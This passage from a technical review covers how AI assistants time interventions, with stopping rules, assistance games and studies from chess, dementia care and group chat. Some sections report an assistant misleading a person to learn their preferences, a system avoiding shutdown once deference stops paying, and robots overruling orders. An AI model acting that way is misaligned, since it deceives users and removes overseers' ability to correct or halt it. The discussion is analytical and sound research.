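Each increase in the limit roughly doubles the time between false alarms and adds about three moves of delay. Gary Lorden and George Moustakides later proved that CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case delay for a given average time to a false alarm, though other methods can be faster on average. When Halme and Koivunen gave several methods the same false-alarm rate in a simulation, CUSUM had the smallest maximum delay, but Shiryaev's method detected many later changes sooner.

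A version of CUSUM due to Vincent Poor allows for harm that grows while the assistant waits. If each step of delay does β times as much harm as the one before, this version adds log β to the score at every step, so the alarm comes sooner. All these methods assume that the observer knows how people behave before and after the change. The alarm may never sound if somebody switches to a goal the assistant has never considered.

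### A principal who is still learning

People may also be unsure what they want until they have tried something. Their early moves are then partly experiments. Suppose the first six moves in the file example are experiments that carry no information about the final goal. In a quarter of runs, the assistant reaches ±4 during those six moves and finishes the job, with an even chance of being wrong. Its overall error rate is 20 per cent. Ignoring the first six moves would bring the rate back to 5.9 per cent but add six moves of delay.

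*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell et al., 2019) studies a robot that helps a person who is learning which option is best in a multi-armed bandit, a problem of choosing repeatedly between options with unknown average rewards. In each round the person requests an option, the robot decides which option to use, and the person sees the reward. The robot sees only the requests.

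If people already know what they like and only make random slips, the robot can use the option they request most often. This can fail with someone who is still learning. Suppose the better of two options happens to give poor results at first. The person stops requesting it, the robot copies them, and neither discovers the mistake. Watching for longer doesn't help, because the person is no longer producing new evidence. Chan and colleagues prove that a robot can avoid this by occasionally trying every option itself, as long as the person most often requests whichever option has done best so far.

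In simulations with four options and 50 rounds, robots assisted simulated people who used one of five learning strategies. For four of the strategies, a robot that assumed the person already knew the best option did worse than no help. When the person usually chose the option with the best record, a robot with the right model added 2.1 to the total reward, while the robot with the wrong model reduced it by 4.0. When the robot had to choose each round between acting and letting the person act, the best policies it learned were to try the options first so that the person could learn about them, then watch what the person chose, and finally act on that choice. Intervening can therefore be useful before the assistant has any evidence about the goal, if it helps the person find out what they want.

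Good learners weren't always the easiest to help. One simple strategy repeats an option after a success and switches at random after a failure. It does badly alone, but each request reveals to the robot whether the last option succeeded, so with the robot's help it did almost as well as the best unassisted strategy. The learners were all computer programs, and people may not learn in any of these ways.

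*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) asks what an observer can infer from a learner without intervening. The paper first considers a no-regret learner, whose average shortfall against the best fixed choice shrinks to zero over time. The observer can find this learner's best action by guessing that it is whatever the learner did last. But the observer can't in general find out how much the learner values the alternatives, because someone who always makes the same choice might strongly prefer it or be indifferent between all of them.

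This matters because the assistant's threshold depends on the losses from wrong actions. Watching a decisive person may show that they want the originals kept, but not whether losing them would cost 100 or 1,000. The observer can do better if the learner's choices are noisy and the probability of each choice rises exponentially with its estimated value. How often the learner chooses each option then reveals its relative value. For this learner, Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove bounds on the error in the estimated values, though the observer must know how noisy the choices are. They also note that the model doesn't fully capture the limits of human reasoning.

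### A principal who reacts

People who know that an assistant is learning from them may act differently in order to be understood. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves that this can be the best thing to do. The person may accept a smaller reward from an action because the robot can learn more about the goal from it. In a navigation task, for example, an instructive demonstration passes through both valuable places on a map so that the robot learns about each.

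A person's teaching helps most if the assistant interprets it correctly. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) tested simulated teams on a cooking task with four recipes. Teams prepared the right recipe much more often when the person acted so as to teach the robot, and their results suffered less when the person made mistakes. A review, *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021), reports that algorithms for inferring goals can learn more from people who are deliberately demonstrating a task than from people who are just doing it.

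An assistant that wrongly expects to be taught can do harm by acting too soon. Suppose the delay cost is 1, a deliberately clear person makes the right move 90 per cent of the time, and an ordinary person does so two times in three. An assistant that expects the clear person should stop at net evidence of 2. If it meets the ordinary person instead, it errs 20 per cent of the time and its total cost is 23.6. An assistant that expects the ordinary person but meets the clear one waits for net evidence of 4, and its total cost is 5.0. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) proves more generally that when a person and a robot share the same payoff, a robot that takes actions at face value and meets a person who teaches does better than a robot that expects teaching and meets a person who doesn't.

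A person may also respond to the assistant's silence by repeating a gesture, exaggerating it or starting to finish the job alone. An assistant that counts each repetition as a separate move is double counting again.

An assistant might try to get clearer evidence of a person's preferences by changing what the person sees. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) examines this possibility in assistance games where each side may see only part of the situation. In one example, a person chooses between two computers. Both are built around ordinary processors, but the assistant makes one look as though it is built around graphics chips. The person's choice reveals which type they prefer, and the assistant can use this when it books computers for them later.

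The trick gives the assistant information that it would not get by watching an honest choice, but it misleads the person. Emmons and colleagues prove that it can be optimal even for an assistant that fully shares the person's goal, if the person simply picks the best option on offer. The trick is unnecessary if both sides can message each other freely. In practice, messages take time and people misunderstand them, so Emmons and colleagues expect the incentive to remain. A designer can still rule out such tricks and let the assistant ask, despite these drawbacks.

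### A goal missing from the list

Suppose the person wants to move the originals to an archive, a goal that isn't on the assistant's list. If they keep dragging files out of the folder, two moves in three may look like steps towards removal. With limits of ±4, the assistant deletes the originals in 94.1 per cent of runs. Raising the limits to ±8 to be more cautious increases this to 99.6 per cent. Watching for longer makes the assistant more confident in the wrong goal, because its belief shifts towards whichever goal on its list best predicts the person's moves.

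One partial remedy is to add "something else" to the list. Suppose this catch-all starts with a probability of 10 per cent, and removal and keeping start with 45 per cent each. Under the catch-all, moves are equally likely to point either way. If the first four moves all point to removal, the belief in removal is 88 per cent. If net evidence reaches 4 only after 28 moves, that belief is 74 per cent and "something else" has risen to 21 per cent. The assistant's beliefs now depend on how mixed the moves were as well as on the net evidence. But the catch-all would not protect the files of somebody whose archiving looks just like removal.

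*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order at each step and decides whether to follow it. The robot estimates the person's preferences from all the orders so far, as weights on a list of features. With a correct model, the best robot never does worse on average than one that always obeys, and does better if the person sometimes gives bad orders. As it learns, it obeys less often, until it follows only the orders that serve the person's preferences.

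In simulations, a robot whose list of features included irrelevant ones obeyed more than it would have with the correct list, but still did better than one that always obeyed. A robot whose list was missing features obeyed less than it should have and could do worse than one that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend erring on the side of too many features.

They also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders. For each one, it estimates the person's preferences from that order alone and checks whether it would choose the same action based on that estimate. It nearly always should, because the estimate is the set of preferences that makes the order most probable. If it often wouldn't, the robot's model probably can't represent what the person wants, and the robot should keep obeying. In simulations, this check improved results when features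 were missing and did no harm otherwise.

### Should a confident assistant stop deferring?

A stopping rule does not require a confident assistant to give way when the person objects, because the assistant treats the objection as one more observation. Suppose an objection is nine times as likely if the person wants the originals kept as it is if they want them removed. At net evidence of 4, an objection would lower the assistant's belief that the person wants them removed from 94.1 to 64 per cent, and the assistant would go back to watching. But if the assistant had counted ten files dragged in one gesture as ten moves, its belief would fall only to 99.1 per cent, and it would delete the files despite the objection.

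*Updated deference*, an essay on the problem of fully updated deference, argues that this is a general weakness of using uncertainty to keep an AI system under human control. An uncertain system has a reason to let people shut it down, because they know something about its goal that it doesn't. However, it could do better by learning what they know and then pursuing the goal itself. Once it has learned all it can, it has no reason to defer. If it can foresee that point, it also has a reason to avoid being shut down before reaching it.

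*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) records an exchange about this argument between Stuart Russell, who helped develop assistance games, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Russell replied that a system that starts with broad uncertainty will act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing while it can still learn. He said it would become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had assigned the true goal zero probability. Even then, people would probably be far better off than they could make themselves if the system pursued a goal that gave them 99.9 per cent of the possible benefit. He also questioned whether a system could resist shutdown just to keep observing, since it could not be sure that resisting was harmless.

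Yudkowsky answered that a system stops exploring when it expects no further useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. He also expects that any learning rule people now know how to write would lead a system to values far from human ones. People would have no need to correct a system built with a perfect rule, but if they had made a mistake in the rule, they could not correct the system.

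They disagree mainly about whether the system could end up with a wrong model that no evidence would correct. The archive example shows that this can happen even in a very small problem. It also weakens Russell's reply about near misses, because two goals can predict almost the same behaviour even though the person loses far more under one than the other. Russell's argument requires the list of candidate goals to include one whose consequences are close to those of the true goal, and watching the person can't establish that it does.

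But the example doesn't show that a broad list would fail in the same way, and an assistant that always obeyed would lose the benefit of overruling bad orders. Milli and colleagues hope that robots will eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but want them to err on the side of obedience while their models are unreliable. In a file-sorting program, a designer can do this by making "stop" a command that halts the job regardless of what the program has inferred. This is harder with a system that can foresee such a command and plan to avoid it, and *updated deference* concludes that uncertainty about the goal does not by itself solve that problem.

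## Measuring whether an intervention was well timed

An assistant with a wrong model of its principal can be confident but mistaken, so its own beliefs can't show whether its timing is good. Researchers have instead tested whether the principal ended up better off, whether human judges agreed with the timing, and whether the user approved of it.

In the file example, the first standard is the total expected cost, and we can use it to judge a rule only over many runs. Even with the best possible timing, which comes from a limit of ±4 on net evidence, the assistant finishes wrongly in one run in 17. An assistant that follows the poor rule of acting after a single move still finishes correctly in two runs out of three.

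Chance also makes small differences in timing hard to detect. Suppose a trial gives one group an assistant with a limit of 4 and another group one with a limit of 3. The average costs are 16.5 and 18.1, but individual runs vary so much that the trial would need about 4,700 people per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Detecting the difference between limits of 4 and 1 would take only about 70 people per group.

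### Outcomes in chess

The virtual-reality and door-opening studies could count the seconds or actions that each person saved. In chess, a single override affects the result only through the moves that follow it. Narayanan and colleagues therefore value an override by how the human is likely to play afterwards. Let V(s) be the player's expected score from position s without help, where a win counts 1 and a draw 1/2. Let Q(s, a) be the expected score if the assistant plays move a and the human plays the rest of the game. Then

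gain from intervening = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The assistant should play the move with the largest gain. A strong chess engine may choose a different move, because it evaluates moves as if all later play will be perfect. That move may lead a weak player into a position they can't handle.

If the assistant could see the whole game in advance, it would intervene at the position with the largest gain. During a live game, it has to compare the gain available now with the gain it can expect if it waits. Suppose the gain at each of the player's moves is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 percentage points, whatever the earlier gains were. At the last move, the assistant should accept any gain. With one more move to come, it should intervene only for a gain above 5 points, and with ten more to come, only above 8.6. Over eleven moves, this rule gains 8.7 points on average, while an assistant with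 perfect foresight would gain 9.2.

To estimate the gains, Narayanan and colleagues trained a model of human play on 256 million positions from Lichess, an online chess site. The model predicts how a player of a given rating would continue. In simulations from 500,000 random positions, they compared the human's own move, the move preferred by the chess engine Stockfish, and the move with the largest gain for a player of that rating. The move with the largest gain won most often at every rating. Its lead over Stockfish's move was more than 2 per cent for players rated 800 but only about 0.3 per cent for players rated 2400, who are better at following up the engine's moves.

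In simulations of whole games, the assistant could intervene repeatedly, whenever the gain exceeded a fixed threshold. For players rated 800, choosing moves by their gain was better than using Stockfish even when the assistant made half of the player's moves. For players rated 2400, it was better only when the assistant made no more than about one move in 20. The gain is calculated on the assumption that the human will play the rest of the game, and this assumption becomes less accurate the more often the assistant intervenes.

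In the trial with people, 20 players played 600 games. Each played ten games after a typical human move, ten after Stockfish's move and ten after the move with the largest gain. Players rated below 2000 won significantly more often after the move with the largest gain than after either of the others. Between 2000 and 2400, it was no better than Stockfish's move. The simulations had predicted an advantage of at least 20 percentage points at every level, but the actual advantage over Stockfish's move was more than 35 points for the weakest players and zero for the strongest. The model of human play therefore seems to have predicted poorly how well the weakest and strongest players would handle the positions after Stockfish's moves.

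The trial tested which move to recommend but not when to recommend it. Narayanan and colleagues selected 100 positions in advance where they expected a large difference, and started each game just after the chosen move. They explain that random positions might have required tens of thousands of games because the expected differences are so small. The design also assumed that players always follow the advice.

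### COACH, an assistant for handwashing

COACH, a system from the 2000s that guided people with dementia through washing their hands, had to decide when to act while a person was busy with the task. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Task Assistance for Persons with Dementia* (Boger, Poupart and colleagues) had already treated this kind of help as a decision theory problem. *Automated Handwashing Assistance For Persons With Dementia Using Video* (Hoey, Poupart and colleagues, 2009) describes a later version of COACH built as a POMDP.

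A camera above the sink tracked the person's hands and the towel. COACH used their positions to update its estimates of how far the person had got, whether they were aware of what they were doing and how they responded to prompts. It could then do nothing, play a spoken or video prompt, or call a caregiver. Finishing the task earned a large reward. Each prompt carried a penalty, which was higher if the prompt was more detailed or the person was more aware, because unnecessary help can make people feel less independent. When the estimates were very uncertain, the best action could be to wait and see what the person did.

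In simulations, the POMDP policy earned an average reward of 4.8. A policy with hand-set thresholds earned 4.6, one that treated the most likely state as certain earned 2.9, and one that always did nothing earned 0.5. The POMDP policy was not significantly better than the first two alternatives.

*The COACH prompting system to assist older adults with dementia through handwashing* (Mihailidis, Boger and colleagues, 2008) reports a trial with six people in a care home. Each washed their hands once every weekday for eight weeks, alternating two weeks with a caregiver's usual help and two weeks with COACH. The five people with moderate dementia completed an average of 4.9 of the five steps without a caregiver when using COACH and 4.4 when not using it, an increase of 11 per cent. They needed 0.6 interactions with the caregiver per wash instead of 1.7. The paper gives this reduction as 66 per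 cent in its results and 60 per cent in its summary. The person with severe dementia completed more steps alone with COACH but needed about as many interactions as before.

The improvement faded when the researchers withdrew COACH and returned when they brought it back, so practice alone probably doesn't explain it. But two of the five people could already do nearly everything without help, and a third person ignored almost every prompt to use the soap unless it came from a human.

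COACH helped even though much of its timing was poor. It missed 11 per cent of people's errors, and 152 of its 299 prompts were unnecessary. These false alarms irritated and confused people, and one participant often told the device to "shut up". After a miss, people usually couldn't finish alone, and COACH often had to call the caregiver. Waiting sometimes let people resume a step after a pause that a human caregiver might not have tolerated. At other times COACH waited so long that the person had completed one or more wrong steps before it corrected them.

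Many of the false alarms came from a safeguard against outdated estimates. After the person had finished washing, COACH gradually lowered its estimate of the probability that their hands were clean, so that it could recover if the estimate was wrong. As a result, it told people who dried their hands slowly to use the soap. Shiryaev's update for a changing goal can behave similarly. If the chance of a change is 5 per cent per step, 14 steps that carry no information raise the probability of a change from zero to 51 per cent. Setting that chance too high will cause false alarms whenever the person pauses.

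The trial compared COACH to help from a caregiver, so it measured the benefit of the whole system. It had no group that received the same prompts at fixed intervals, so it couldn't show how much the POMDP's timing contributed.

### Agreement with human judges

Outcome trials are slow and expensive, so many researchers instead compare an assistant's timing with examples of good timing collected from people. In *FLUID*, Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2026) used recordings of instructors guiding learners through physical tasks such as making coffee. The instructors watched through a camera worn by the learner and spoke when they thought it useful.

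For each intervention that the learner had not asked for, the researchers marked the first sign that help might be needed (t₁), the moment when the evidence became sufficient (t₂) and the last moment when help would still be useful (t₃). An assistant that gives the same help at time t then receives a score between 0 and 1:

before t₂: score = 1 − 0.7 × ((t₂ − t) / (t₂ − t₁))²

from t₂ onwards: score = √cos(90° × (t − t₂) / (t₃ − t₂))

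The score is zero for help given outside the window from t₁ to t₃. If t₁, t₂ and t₃ are 0, 10 and 20 seconds, help scores 0.83 at 5 seconds, 1 at 10 and 0.84 at 15.

Three researchers rated how appropriate each of 79 instructor remarks would have been at six different times. The windows matched their ratings better than a fixed window around the time the instructor actually spoke. The curved score also matched the ratings better than a score that fell in a straight line on either side of t₂.

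However, the score always peaks when the evidence becomes sufficient, whereas in stopping theory the best moment depends on how harmful a miss and a false alarm would be. Suppose the probability that help is needed rises steadily from zero at t₁ to 1 at t₂, ten seconds later. If someone is reaching towards a hot pan, missing a needed warning might do nine times as much harm as a false alarm. Horvitz's threshold is then 10 per cent, which the probability reaches after one second, but a warning at that point scores only 0.43. If a false alarm is instead nine times as harmful as a miss, the threshold is 90 per cent, and a warning after nine seconds, when the probability reaches it, scores 0.99.

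The best moment to warn about the pan may be later than one second, because waiting brings more evidence. But if the person could touch the pan at any time, the best moment is well before ten seconds. The score reflects urgency after t₂, since it falls faster when t₃ comes sooner, but before t₂ it penalises an early warning about a burn in the same way as an early reminder about a spoon. The ratings behind the score came from one set of recordings, so they may fit ordinary kitchen tasks better than dangerous ones.

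The same event also calls for different responses in different settings. In one set of recordings, where learners had the recipe and worked at their own pace, only 12.9 per cent of completed steps led to a remark that the learner needed. In the other set, where learners relied on the instructor, 65.9 per cent did. An assistant that spoke after every completed step would speak far too often in the first setting.

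Human instructors averaged 0.92 and 0.88 on unrequested help in the two sets, and no AI system scored above 0.07. The human scores are high partly because the researchers derived the windows from what these instructors did. Poor timing explains some of the systems' low scores. When Zhao and colleagues told Google's Gemini 3.8 Live exactly when to speak, its score rose from 0.06 to 0.26. Telling it what had just happened as well raised the score to 0.35, so the system was also poor at detecting what was wrong and choosing what to say.

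A score for needed help does not measure unnecessary help. Zhao and colleagues compared their own assistant with a simpler version that only asked a language model whether to speak. In the recordings of self-paced learners, the simpler version scored 0.12 on unrequested help, against 0.05 for the full assistant. But it made about 15 such remarks a minute, compared with the full assistant's 1.3, and more than 60 per cent of them repeated earlier ones. Zhao and colleagues therefore also measure how many of an assistant's remarks were correct and on time.

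### When the judges disagree

*When Should AI Chime In?* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people agree on the right moment for an AI to speak in a group chat. In its benchmark, PITCH, 89 people held 35 conversations in groups of two to four, then wrote 384 factual messages that could have helped. For each message, the group's members separately chose the ideal place in the conversation and a range of acceptable ones, or said it should not appear.

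The people who placed the messages agreed on the ideal place for only 30 per cent of them. For one message in ten, the earliest and latest choices were at least 19 turns apart. For 77 per cent, however, at least one place was acceptable to everyone. Most of the disagreement remained after discussion, since people who reviewed their ideal place after seeing the others' choices kept it 85 per cent of the time. Some messages suited two moments equally well. One person placed a suggestion about snacks where the group first mentioned food, and another placed it where the subject came up again much later. A score based on a single correct moment would count one of these placements as wrong.

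Wang and colleagues then gave the messages to 15 AI models. When the models could see the whole conversation, they chose somebody's ideal place for 57.8 per cent of messages. When they saw one turn at a time and had to decide whether to speak, this fell to 19.0 per cent. They spoke before anyone's acceptable range began in 46.4 per cent of cases, and after every range had ended in only 1.0 per cent. On the same live task, people who had not taken part in the chats chose an ideal place 23.7 per cent of the time and spoke too early 39.7 per cent of the time.

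The models seem to have made the static-threshold mistake of comparing acting now with never acting, when they could also have waited. In 92.8 per cent of the reasons they gave for speaking, they said only that the message was relevant at that point. In 0.14 per cent, they considered whether a better moment might come later. When the models could see five turns ahead, the share of ideal placements rose only to 22.4 per cent.

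Part of the bias towards speaking early comes from the task itself, because the first "yes" is final. If a model has a 3 per cent chance of wrongly saying yes at each turn, it will speak too early 53 per cent of the time when the acceptable range begins after 25 turns. A live assistant has the same problem, so it needs a much lower error rate per decision than a test of separate decisions would suggest.

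The human judgements also have a weakness, because participants made them after the conversation had ended. In the file example, a judge who had learned the person's goal would say that the assistant should have finished before the first move. An assistant trying to match this judgement would be wrong half the time. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their participants knew what came next and that a real message might have changed the conversation.

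### Timing for robots and other devices

In *Proactive Physical AI through Continuous Observation and Timely Intervention*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) applied the standard of human judgement to assistants that watch the physical world and act without a request. In one example, the assistant has to notice that a pot is about to boil over. Their system, ProAgent, uses one model to decide when to respond and another to decide what to say or do.

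In tests on recorded video, ProAgent scored 42.4 per cent on F1, which combines false alarms and misses, when the researchers told it what kind of help to give. The best competing system scored 36.2 per cent. When the researchers described only its general responsibilities, ProAgent scored 33.5 per cent. LiveStar came close with 32.0 per cent, but it responded at the wrong time 7.65 times a minute, compared with 0.18 for ProAgent. Another system almost never responded at the wrong time but scored only 1.1 per cent, because it hardly ever responded.

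The researchers also ran 60 cases with a Reachy Mini robot. When guiding someone through a task, ProAgent had an average timing error of 1.3 seconds, compared with 5.5 seconds for the best competitor. The errors were 1.3 and 1.6 seconds when giving warnings, and 2.0 and 9.0 seconds when responding to other human needs. ProAgent also completed more of the required steps than the best competitor in all three groups.

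Some of ProAgent's advantage may come from speed rather than better decisions about when to respond. In the video tests, it produced its first words about 1.1 seconds after deciding to respond, while three commercial models took 15 to 20 seconds, partly because they ran on remote servers. A response that slow can miss a short window even when the decision to respond was good. But training the timing model raised F1 from 30.5 to 42.4 per cent with the response model unchanged, so better decisions also mattered. Yang and colleagues caution that a timely response to a recorded video does not establish a physical benefit.

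### The user's approval

Users can judge aspects of timing that outcome measures miss, such as whether an interruption was annoying. They may also value control more than speed, as some people did in the shared-control studies. *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* reports a test of this standard with Rush Hour, a puzzle in which players slide cars around a grid to free one of them.

In *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI*, the 66 participants had $3 for each puzzle and lost 1 cent per second, plus 5 cents for each move the AI made. One group could ask for help with a button. A second group set a timer before each puzzle, and the AI stepped in if they did nothing for that long. The third group had no help. All three groups made similar progress and used their money about equally efficiently. Help arrived after an average of 7.3 seconds with the timer and 4.7 seconds with the button.

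The evidence that people prefer help triggered by inactivity is weak. People with the timer rated the AI's helpfulness at 5.0 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for the button, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.097). It became significant only when the researchers adjusted for how often people had used help or how far they had progressed. Ratings of the quality of the help followed the same pattern, while three other ratings did not differ significantly with or without adjustment. The adjusted results are harder to interpret because the timer may have affected how much help people used.

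Preferences also varied with how people approached the puzzle. In the group without help, ten of the twelve who planned ahead said they would want help only on request. Five of the nine who worked by trial and error would have liked help after failed attempts.

Approval can also conflict with the outcome. People who used more help rated the AI more highly, but the group with the timer ended with significantly less money than the group without help. In the file example, a person might be pleased when the assistant removes the originals after one move, then discover months later that they needed the backup. People also can't rate help that never arrived unless they know the assistant could have given it.

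### Rules from costs and rules from examples

The systems in these studies decide when to intervene in very different ways.

| System | How it decides when to intervene |
|---|---|
| Chess assistant | Calculates the gain from each override; intervenes above a fixed threshold in whole-game simulations |
| COACH | Calculates a policy from penalties and rewards, including for waiting |
| Zhao and colleagues' assistant | Asks a general AI model to weigh the evidence |
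| Models tested on PITCH | Answer yes or no after each turn |
| ProAgent | Learns from videos labelled with the right times to respond |
| Rush Hour timer | Waits for a period of inactivity that the user has set |

COACH comes closest to a computed stopping rule, although its solution was approximate and part of its timing was preset. It consulted its policy only when the person's hands moved enough to change the system's belief, or when they had not moved for a fixed time. The chess assistant calculates the value of an intervention but uses a fixed threshold regardless of how much of the game is left. ProAgent learned when to respond from 224,268 training sequences and did not calculate the value of waiting.

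An assistant that learns from labelled examples also learns the costs the labellers had in mind. If somebody then uses it for more urgent work, it will wait too long, like the file-sorting assistant whose designer set the delay cost too low. A designer can reduce this problem by learning probabilities from the examples and calculating the threshold separately, as Fu, Tan and colleagues did in *PRISM*, provided the probabilities are well calibrated.

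Someone has to supply the costs for a computed rule. Hoey and colleagues set COACH's costs by hand, using what they knew about handwashing. A single preset waiting time still suited some people better than others, and Mihailidis and colleagues planned to adjust the pauses to each person's dementia and responsiveness.
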